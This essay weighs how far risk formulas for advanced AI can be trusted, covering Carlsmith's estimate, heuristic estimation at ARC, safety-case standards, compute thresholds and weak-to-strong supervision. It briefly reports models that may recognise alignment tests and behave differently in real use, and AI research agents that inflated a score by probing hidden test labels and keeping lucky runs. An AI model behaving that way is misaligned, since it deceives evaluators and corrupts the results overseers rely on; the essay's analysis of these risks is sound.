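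Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one fully accounts for the earlier stages having occurred, which people find hard to do. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%, and ten stages at 90% each give a total of only 35%. A list of stages also describes only one route to the outcome. Carlsmith's figure, for instance, excludes catastrophes in which people use obedient AI systems to seize power.

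Carlsmith defined his probabilities as conditional, which meets the formal part of the objection. To check for the psychological part, he wrote a shorter version with three premises, and it also gave about 5%. He didn't put much weight on this check, since he had "gotten used to thinking in terms of the six premises". I would trust it more if the three-premise estimates had come from people who had never seen the six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. His estimate had doubled but was still well within his earlier range of 1% to 40%, so a reader who had remembered the range would have had little to revise.

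The objection also applies to arguments that catastrophe is likely. Someone can list six things that must all go right for humanity to keep control, give each a 65% chance, and conclude that catastrophe is 92% likely. A reader who sees only one of the two lists should try writing the other.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Astronomers have had the same problem with the Drake equation, a 1961 formula that estimates the number of civilisations in our galaxy whose signals we could detect. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions, such as the share of suitable planets on which life begins, and by how long a civilisation keeps transmitting. People who put in their best guesses often get a large number, and then wonder why we haven't detected any signals. This puzzle is known as the Fermi paradox.

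Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the puzzle comes from using single numbers for quantities that nobody knows. In a simplified example, a galaxy has 100 billion stars, and a star has a civilisation only if three unlikely things happen. Each might have a probability of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and we have no idea which. If we use the middle value for all three, we expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is practically zero.

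The only change we now make is to account for our uncertainty about the three probabilities, by considering all 27 combinations of their values. In one combination, all three probabilities are 1 in 10 and the galaxy has about 100 million civilisations. In ten others, the expected number is about one or far less. The average over all 27 is 3.8 million civilisations, which suggests a crowded galaxy, but the chance that it has none at all is 23%.

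Sandberg and colleagues replace the best guesses with realistic ranges and find a substantial probability that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe. The silence is then not very surprising, and we don't need to explain it by supposing that civilisations always destroy themselves or hide.

Ranges also help with Carlsmith's estimate, but in a different way. In the Drake example, we want the chance of getting zero, which an average can't give. Carlsmith wants a single probability. If the errors in his premises are unrelated, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so replacing each premise's probability with a range around it would barely change his 5%.

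Related errors do change the overall probability. For example, someone who is too optimistic about one premise may be too optimistic about all of them. If the low and high columns of the table are equally likely to be right, the overall probability is halfway between 1.6% and 12.7%, or about 7%. Carlsmith notes that sampling from distributions narrowed his range a little but missed some correlations of this sort. It would therefore be useful to state such an estimate as "about 5%, plausibly 1% to 40%, and higher if the premises share a cause".

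### Independence until a reason appears

Multiplying probabilities as if they were unrelated is so common that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, has tried to make the practice mathematically exact. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule that number theorists already use informally, which is to treat quantities as unrelated until you find a reason why they are related. Unlike a proof, an estimate made this way is "defeasible", meaning that a further argument can overturn it even if every earlier step was reasonable.

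A rough formula can estimate the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near n is prime with probability of about 1/log n. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is, both would be prime with probability of about 1/(log n)². Summing this over n up to a million gives about 6,250 pairs. The true count is 8,169, so the estimate has the right order of magnitude but is 24% too low.

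The numbers are related, though. If n is odd, so is n + 2, so both are odd half the time rather than a quarter of the time. Correcting for this doubles the estimate to about 12,500. For two unrelated numbers, the probability that neither is divisible by 3 is 4/9, but for n and n + 2 it is 1/3, which lowers the estimate by a quarter to about 9,400. The same correction for 5 brings it to about 8,800, and including every larger prime brings it to about 8,250, 1% above the true count. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but mathematicians are confident of it largely because of calculations like this.

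Ignoring a single fact can also make such an estimate badly wrong. If we assume that whether n is prime is independent of whether n + 1 is prime, we get the same estimate of 6,250 pairs up to a million. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, and 2 is the only even prime, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

The twin primes example also shows why the rule is hard to formalise. The correction for odd numbers was valid, but it increased the estimate's error from 24% to 53%. Someone who wanted a high estimate could have stopped there. Christiano and colleagues want a "heuristic estimator", a procedure that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the arguments that experts find convincing without also accepting spurious ones. They list conditions that a good estimator should meet and describe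 a simple candidate that is inadequate.

ARC is interested in this because testing is poor at finding rare failures. If an AI system does something disastrous on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. An estimator could instead calculate the probability of disaster from the network's structure, treating its parts as unrelated except where someone has found a connection. The presumption would have to be revisable, because a real network might have an undiscovered connection that changes the estimate.

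In February 2025 ARC's Eric Neyman published a conjecture about when surprising patterns have explanations. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Suppose a random reversible circuit maps 30 bits to 30 bits. About a million of its inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also does. If we treat these chances as independent, we expect about 1,000 such cases, and the chance of none is around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with none would therefore be an extremely unlikely coincidence unless its design explained it.

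The conjecture is that every circuit of this kind has a fairly short explanation that a fast program can check. The program must also reject every proposed explanation for at least 99% of random circuits, since otherwise a program that accepted everything would qualify. The conjecture is unproven, but unlike the slogan "coincidences have reasons", it is precise enough to be refuted.

Later in 2025 ARC described a more practical goal: finding methods that estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does for the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to match because it works on any network, whether or not anyone understands it. In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a set of small trained networks to practise on. Each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, compared with billions in a modern chatbot, and ARC described them as "uninterpreted".

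## Deciding how much evidence a formula needs before it guides a decision

A formula that is good enough to suggest an experiment may be much too weak to justify releasing a model. The evidence it needs depends on how much the decision relies on it, how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo the decision. A developer who uses the fitted over-optimisation curve only to choose n for best-of-n sampling needs little support for it, because a slightly wrong n loses about 1% of the gain and is easy to change. An argument that a new system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe needs far more support.

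### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated risk is the probability of a disaster on the condition that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the missing part. If X means that the disaster happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X)=P(A)\,P(X\mid A)+\big(1-P(A)\big)\,P(X\mid \text{not }A).$$

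Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. The report has one chance in a thousand of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is really 1%. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, to the risk, which makes the total about ten thousand times the report's figure.

A more extreme figure in the report would not change the result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same two guesses about flaws, the estimated probability of disaster is again one in 100,000.

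The equation is a theorem, but anyone who uses it has to guess two of its inputs. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand for both in their example, which gives a total of one in a million. They consider one in a thousand an optimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Flaws also occur in mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, or about four in 1,000, within a day of releasing them.

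The correction matters only for extreme probabilities. If the report had put the risk at 10%, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw could move that estimate only to between 9.99% and 10.09%. Near-certain predictions of disaster need the same correction in the other direction, so a supposed proof that alignment is impossible shouldn't make anyone 99.9999% sure that it is.

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old contained an error of theory, because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made an error in their model by leaving out a reaction of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

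This division shows how much a proof assistant can help. If an argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of an inadequate theory, a one-in-100 chance of an inadequate model and a one-in-1,000 chance of a wrong calculation, its overall chance of a flaw is about 1.2%. Checking the calculation in Lean would reduce this only to about 1.1%, because most of the doubt is about whether the model fits the world.

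A second argument can help much more, if it is independent. Two independent arguments that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw will both fail only one time in a million. In the first example, that reduces the total risk from one in 100,000 to about one in 90 million. But if the second argument has a 50% chance of failing whenever the first does, the total falls only by half. The LHC's safety analysis, for example, used two arguments that back each other up. The first was that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate. The second was that if they didn't, black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

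An older collider in New York State had started running with a weaker safety case. A 1999 analysis put the yearly risk that it would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The safety case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the gap was harmless, but nobody could have known that when the collider started.

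Decision-makers can also start from the risk they would accept and use the formula to work out how reliable the argument must be. If they would accept a risk of one in a million, and the risk given a flaw is 1%, the argument must have less than one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, a standard few arguments about AI could meet.

One objection is that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems equally likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. The correction therefore matters only when there is a specific reason to think one choice is more dangerous than the other.

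### How other fields grade their models

Engineers and bankers have long had to decide how far to trust a computer model. Their standards require them to assess each use of a model separately, so the same model may need little evidence for one purpose and a lot for another.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts simulations as part of the evidence for medical devices. Its guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), covers models built from physics or other first principles. Mezher (2022), in *Computational modeling and simulation*, describes the draft guidance as a nine-step framework that draws heavily on ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The standard combines two grades: model influence, which is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence,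 and decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong decision would be. The grades are usually words such as "low" and "high", so combining them takes judgement, even though people often describe the result as a product.

Suppose a company simulates metal fatigue in a heart stent. If it uses the simulation only to choose which size to test in the laboratory, the simulation has little influence, because the laboratory test will reveal a mistake. If the simulation replaces the test, its influence is high and a mistake could kill a patient. The company then needs much better evidence that the software solves its equations correctly, that the results match measurements, and that those measurements were made under conditions like those inside a patient.

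NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. During that flight, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had hit the wing. The foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the program's test data. Crater predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the prediction because the program usually overestimated. They could not know whether it would still overestimate so far outside its tested range.

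The standard's first edition, from 2008, also accounts for how much a decision depends on the model and how serious the consequences could be. It scores the model's credibility from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, including the quality of the input data and the model's record in earlier use. A model gets the highest validation score only if its results agree with data from the real system in its real environment, and a lower score if they agree only with experiments on simpler problems.

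US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written with two other agencies, grades a model's "materiality" by its purpose and by how much of the business depends on it. Models with higher materiality warrant closer oversight. The guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough authority to get the model changed. It also recommends comparing predictions with outcomes and checking whether several models depend on the same assumption. However, supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

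### What carries over to AI

None of these standards was written for the systems that worry alignment researchers. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that the FDA's guidance does not apply to standalone machine-learning models. The bank guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, though the bank agencies plan to ask for information about such models, according to KPMG (2026).

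But a formula that estimates the risk from an AI system is a model, and the same principles can apply to it. An independent critic can challenge Carlsmith's six probabilities much as they would challenge a bank's credit model. The warning about shared assumptions also applies, because three forecasts that all extend METR's trend share any error in METR's tasks and so provide much less support than three independent forecasts. The bank guidance's definitions fit less well, because they exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and so would exclude a product of six judgements, even if a government relied on it for a major decision.

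Testing against a comparable system is the most important practice that doesn't carry over to formulas about superintelligent systems. A bank can wait to see whether thousands of loans are repaid, and a stent maker can flex a stent millions of times. Nobody can test a formula about superintelligence on a superintelligent system, so it couldn't get NASA's highest score for validation. The closest available evidence comes from weaker models, and using it requires assuming that stronger ones will behave similarly.

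Unlike a stent, an AI system can also respond to being tested. David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, warns that the latest models may recognise an alignment test, do well on it and behave differently in real use, as Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports.

Developers can still gather evidence in stages. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it studied smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. But OpenAI already knew about those failures when it built the safeguards,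 so the replay resembles checking a curve against the points used to fit it. Developers would get stronger evidence by publishing a prediction about each new model before training it and recording the errors over several generations. If the errors grow with each generation, the formula is a poor guide to the next.

AI companies already take severity and reversibility into account. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI prioritizes a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The measurability requirement is a weakness, because a risk can be serious before anyone knows how to measure it. OpenAI has separate research categories for capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria.

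### Thresholds and yardsticks already in use

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer must notify the European Commission and meet extra requirements, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵, while one with 120 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ and exceeds it. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, the larger model's loss is only about 0.2% lower, and nothing changes suddenly at 10²⁵. The threshold rests on the empirical finding that models trained with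 more computing tend to be more capable, but legislators chose the exact number.

The evidence is weak, but the law doesn't rely on it heavily. The presumption is rebuttable, so a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and improvements in efficiency are one reason to do so. If the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026. The threshold also excludes the computing that a finished model uses to reason through its answers.

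The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its own models, sets a threshold at a doubling in the pace of AI progress, meaning one year of growth equal to two average years between 2018 and 2024. The policy measures growth in "effective" training compute, which includes gains in efficiency. Anthropic roughly estimated the average at 35-fold a year, which puts the threshold at about 1,000-fold growth in one year. If the true average was 25-fold, the threshold would be 625-fold, and if it was 50-fold, the threshold would be 2,500-fold.

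The baseline is thus a rough fit, and the factor of two is a judgement about when progress becomes too fast to manage safely. Progress could double in speed before the feedback loop described by Cunningham and colleagues becomes self-sustaining. In a simple loop, if each unit of progress leads to another half unit, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so progress is twice as fast but still depends on growth in staff and computing. The yardstick could therefore give a warning before the loop reaches that more dangerous threshold.

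It would do so only if someone could measure the pace accurately enough. METR's estimate of the recent acceleration at Anthropic has an interval of 1.3 to 3. METR's baseline may differ from the policy's, but an interval that wide can't show whether progress has crossed a threshold of two. Better data on the baseline would be a reason to revise the 1,000-fold figure, as evidence that safety work falls behind at some other speed would be for the factor of two.

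OpenAI's proposal of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but sets no numerical threshold for the evidence required. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover deployment, but by November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move to each new stage.

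Since a safety case is an argument, the flawed-argument formula applies to it. OpenAI's proposal includes some remedies that Ord and colleagues recommend. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run. These rules give the reviewers the authority that bank supervisors look for, but their independence is limited because they are executives of the company that wants to train the model.

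The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that even carrying out the whole list would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that a list of risks can include only those its writers have thought of. A missing risk is an error in the model, and checking the listed risks more carefully won't correct it.

OpenAI has since also proposed numerical limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, based on perplexity together with other tests, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the model's average loss per token, so two models that predict a passage equally well can have different perplexities if they split it into different numbers of tokens. Suppose each has a total loss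 of 2,000 nats on the passage, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. Their average losses are 2 and 1.6 nats per token, so their perplexities are about 7.4 and 5.0.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own values, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity may still be useful for tracking one company's progress. A limit shared between companies would need a common text, a measure that doesn't depend on how each model splits that text into tokens, and evidence that links the measure to danger.

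### Minimum evidence for four uses

The table is a proposal derived from the standards and papers above. No regulator or company has adopted it.

| Use | Theorem | Empirical fit | Heuristic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a research question | A clear statement and a proof sketch | A few measurements, with the tested range stated | A suggestion for what to measure |
| Allocating funds | A proof checked by someone outside the project, with each assumption marked as measured, argued or assumed | Public data, error bars and at least one rival formula | A range, plus a second estimate by someone who hasn't seen the first |
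| Releasing a model | An independently checked proof, measurements showing that the assumptions hold for this model, and monitoring after release | Replication by outsiders, and a held-out test at least as far from the fitted data as the new model is | Enough to justify a delay or more tests, but never the main reason for release |
| Writing a rule | An independently checked proof, evidence that its assumptions hold for the systems covered, and exemptions where they don't | Replication by people with no stake in the rule, a held-out test and a date for review | Enough to trigger scrutiny if the affected party can contest it and the rule has a date for review |

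The requirements assume that the decision depends mainly on the formula. If other strong evidence supports the same decision, it depends less on the formula, so the formula can meet a lower standard. A large, unrecoverable grant may need the same evidence listed for a release.

A heuristic can justify delaying a release but not going ahead with one, because a company can usually release a delayed model later but may be unable to undo a disaster. In the *Columbia* case, the engineers had good reasons to doubt Crater's prediction of damage, but it was still a reason to look at the wing.

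By these standards, the EU threshold has enough support for a rule that triggers scrutiny, though according to the table such a rule should also have a fixed review date. That support would not be enough to ban every model above 10²⁵ operations or to declare every model below that safe.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting for stronger evidence can do harm. It can delay a model that might have helped doctors or programmers, or leave people unprotected until a rule is in place. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options, and people have to work with rough probabilities. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on.

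A rough calculation can show when a delay is worth its cost. Suppose a model has probability p of being dangerous, a test would catch the danger with probability d, and the harm from releasing a dangerous model is H. Each month of delay costs c in lost benefits, and the test takes t months. If the test never fails a safe model, waiting is worthwhile when

$$p\,d\,H>c\,t.$$

With p = 2%, d = 50%, H = 10,000 and c = 20, the left side is 100, so a test is worth a delay of up to five months. If the company could reverse its decision and withdraw the model quickly enough to limit the harm to 100, the left side would be 1, and the test would justify a delay of only about a day and a half. If d is zero, no delay is worthwhile, so anyone who asks for more time should say which test they will run and what result would change their mind.

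This inequality is also a heuristic, and nobody knows p or H for an advanced AI system. It is good enough for identifying which number people disagree about, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how long a delay should be.

Caution has already delayed some AI development. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and Anthropic delayed its next round of initial training by six weeks, as InfoCom reports. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow releases. It has also said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Shared standards would reduce that disadvantage, because a careful company would no longer fall behind its rivals by waiting.

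People who seem to disagree about whether to wait may be discussing different decisions. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls on behalf of OpenAI for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". Robinson wants releases to have layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, as at nuclear power plants. A government could follow both by adopting an imperfect rule now that requires companies to take more time over each release.

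There is often a middle course between waiting and going ahead. The bank guidance covers cases where an urgent need forces a bank to use a model before anyone has validated it. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations, and may restrict its use or monitor it more closely. An AI company could similarly release a model to a small group while tests continue, and a legislature could adopt a threshold that expires after two years unless new evidence supports it.

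## A full assessment of one result: weak models supervising strong ones

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements, which become less reliable as the work gets harder for people to check. For example, few people could say whether a million lines of complicated code are safe to run. Some alignment researchers hope that a strong system can learn a task from a flawed supervisor and become better at it than the supervisor. The sorting procedure described earlier splits the case for this hope into a set of measurements, a theorem and an analogy.

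### What OpenAI measured

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI made the first measurements in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model (trained it further on one task) with correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers to measure how well it could perform with perfect supervision.

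Their measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5, or 50%. The PGR is also 0.5 if the supervisor gets 60%, the student gets 61% and the ceiling is 62%. In the second case, a one-point error in the student's score would move the PGR to 0 or 1, so a PGR means little without the scores used to calculate it.

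The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over 50%. In chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero for the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For reward models, the PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. The reward model result matters most for alignment, because developers use these models to turn human judgements into a training signal.

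Some extra methods helped, but none worked in every setting. One rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when the supervisor disagreed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but with smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. Another method used a chain of models of increasing size, each supervising the next. It improved results in chess but did little for language tasks and nothing for reward models.

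These results have some protection against overfitting. Burns and colleagues often checked their results against the correct answers while developing their methods, but they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout. They fitted no curve, so the results are measurements of particular models, and the paper leaves open whether they extrapolate to much larger gaps between weak and strong models.

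It is also unclear why the student improves on its supervisor, since it is trained to copy it. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the labels should produce a perfect copy and a PGR of zero. In practice, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

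### Experiments since 2025

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested whether a student gains more from a supervisor that knows different things. It used 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. Students gained more when the two models' answers had been less alike before training. This helps explain how a student that starts at 60% could learn from a supervisor at 70% and reach 75%, since each may know answers the other doesn't.

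The highest PGR comes from an Anthropic project that the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in April. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97.

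The 0.23 is roughly consistent with OpenAI's weak results for reward models. The 0.97 is harder to interpret, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They learned to extract hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. They also learned to train many times and keep the run that happened to score highest. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods.

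They therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. The best one also worked for checking mathematics and code, and the other worked only for mathematics. They also adapted a method that had reached 0.78 on the small models to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that the one simple method they tried for eliciting preferences from the larger model failed to draw out its knowledge. Until someone gets a better result at that scale, the 0.97 shows only what is possible for one pair of small models.

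### The theorem and its geometry

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain assumptions

$$\text{strong error}\le\text{weak error}-\text{disagreement}.$$

Each term is an average squared difference. Weak error compares the supervisor with the truth, strong error compares the trained student with the truth, and disagreement compares the trained student with the supervisor. If the weak error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the strong error is at most 0.20.

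The theorem makes no assumptions about the supervisor and three about the student. First, the functions the student can learn must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Second, the true function must be in the set. Third, training must find the function in the set that best fits the supervisor's labels over all possible data, not just a sample.

The proof treats each function as a point, with the average squared difference as the squared distance between points. Training moves the student to the point in the set nearest to the supervisor, called the supervisor's projection onto the set. The line from the student to the supervisor and the line from the student to the truth must then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor. Because the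 set is convex, that step would stay inside it, so the student could not have been at the nearest point. If the angle is exactly 90 degrees, the weak error equals the strong error plus the disagreement, by Pythagoras' theorem. If the angle is wider, the weak error is larger than that sum.

Suppose the student must give the same number in answer to two equally common questions. The correct answers are 2 and 2, but the supervisor says 1 and 4. The student's best fit to those labels is 2.5. The weak error is (1² + 2²)/2, or 2.5, the disagreement is 2.25, and the strong error is 0.25, exactly the difference. The student is more accurate than the supervisor because it couldn't copy the supervisor's mistakes.

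If the correct answers were 1 and 4, the supervisor would be perfect and the student would still answer 2.5. The disagreement would still be 2.25, but all of it would be error added by the student, because the truth is outside the student's set. Disagreement alone therefore can't show whether the student has improved. Charikar and colleagues saw the same reversal when a network with eight layers supervised one with two. They also saw it when the smaller network supervised the larger one but both had little pretraining data, because the smaller one then learned the more useful description of the data. In this theorem, a "strong" model is one that can represent the truth well, whatever its size.

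### How well the relation holds

Real models may come close to the truth without being able to represent it exactly. If the student tunes only a final linear layer, the same geometry gives a ceiling for that case. Let ε be the squared distance from the truth to the nearest function in the set. Then

$$\text{strong error}\le\text{weak error}-\text{disagreement}+2\sqrt{\text{disagreement}\times\varepsilon}.$$

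In the earlier example, an ε of 0.01 raises the ceiling from 0.20 to 0.26. Once ε exceeds a quarter of the disagreement (ε > 0.025 here), the student may be worse than its supervisor. Charikar and colleagues prove a more general version that also allows for limited data. One of its error terms shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples.

In their tests on synthetic data, the gain almost exactly equaled the disagreement. But they built those tasks so that the truth was in or near the student's set, and the student tuned only a linear layer. Under these conditions, Pythagoras' theorem implies near equality, so the close match mostly confirms that the tests met the assumptions.

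The formula fit real data less well. Charikar and colleagues predicted properties of molecules in three datasets, using eight sizes of supervisor for each. In all 24 cases, the student's average error was higher than the limit given by the simple formula, which is the weak error minus the disagreement. With the best supervisor for one dataset, the limit was 0.90 and the actual error was 1.07. For another dataset, the limit was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the actual error was 1.39. Charikar and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the extra error terms are not negligible. The formula did better at ranking supervisors, as choosing the one with the lowest calculated limit gave the best student in two of the three datasets.

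OpenAI's experiments are further from the theorem's assumptions, because Burns and colleagues usually adjusted all of a network's weights. The functions a network can then represent don't form a convex set, since averaging the outputs of two networks generally requires a larger network. Without convexity, a student can do worse than its supervisor. Suppose the student can output only 0 or 3, the truth is 0 and the supervisor outputs 1.6. The student's closest match to the supervisor is 3, so the strong error is 9 and the weak error is 2.56. Charikar and colleagues found that the relation still held for three simple kinds of non-convex set, but only in small synthetic tests.

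Freezing the network and training only its last layer restores convexity for squared error, but the set may then exclude the true function. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues got 72% accuracy by training a simple classifier on the frozen model with correct answers, and 82% by fine-tuning the whole model. Those tasks are also classification tasks, which squared error doesn't suit well.

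### Extensions to other losses

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that obey a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The family includes KL divergence, so the result covers cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, but only if the student is trained to minimise the KL divergence with its own output first and the supervisor's second, the reverse of the normal order. To get round the lack of convexity, the paper makes the student's output a weighted average of k separate output layers, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

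With 100 output layers, students had a lower loss than their supervisors on all four language datasets tested. Larger students disagreed more with the supervisor and had lower losses. However, the gain was consistently smaller than the disagreement. Under the theorem, it should be at least as large, apart from the error term. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the shortfall to the truth lying outside the student's set. When they measured errors against the best strong model's answers instead of the truth, the relation fitted much better. That supports their explanation, but a developer needs to know how far the student is from the truth.

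A lower loss also doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 60% to the right answer on two yes-or-no questions and 1% on a third. It gets two of the three right, with an average loss of 1.88. A model that assigns 45% to the right answer on all three questions gets them all wrong, but its average loss is 0.80.

Other theorems give different reasons for the improvement. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that, in simple models, a student can correct a supervisor that has fitted its own data too closely. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on the student's classification error and warns against training the student for too long on weak labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) objects that theorems based on disagreement typically don't guarantee that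 ordinary gradient-based training will produce the improvement.

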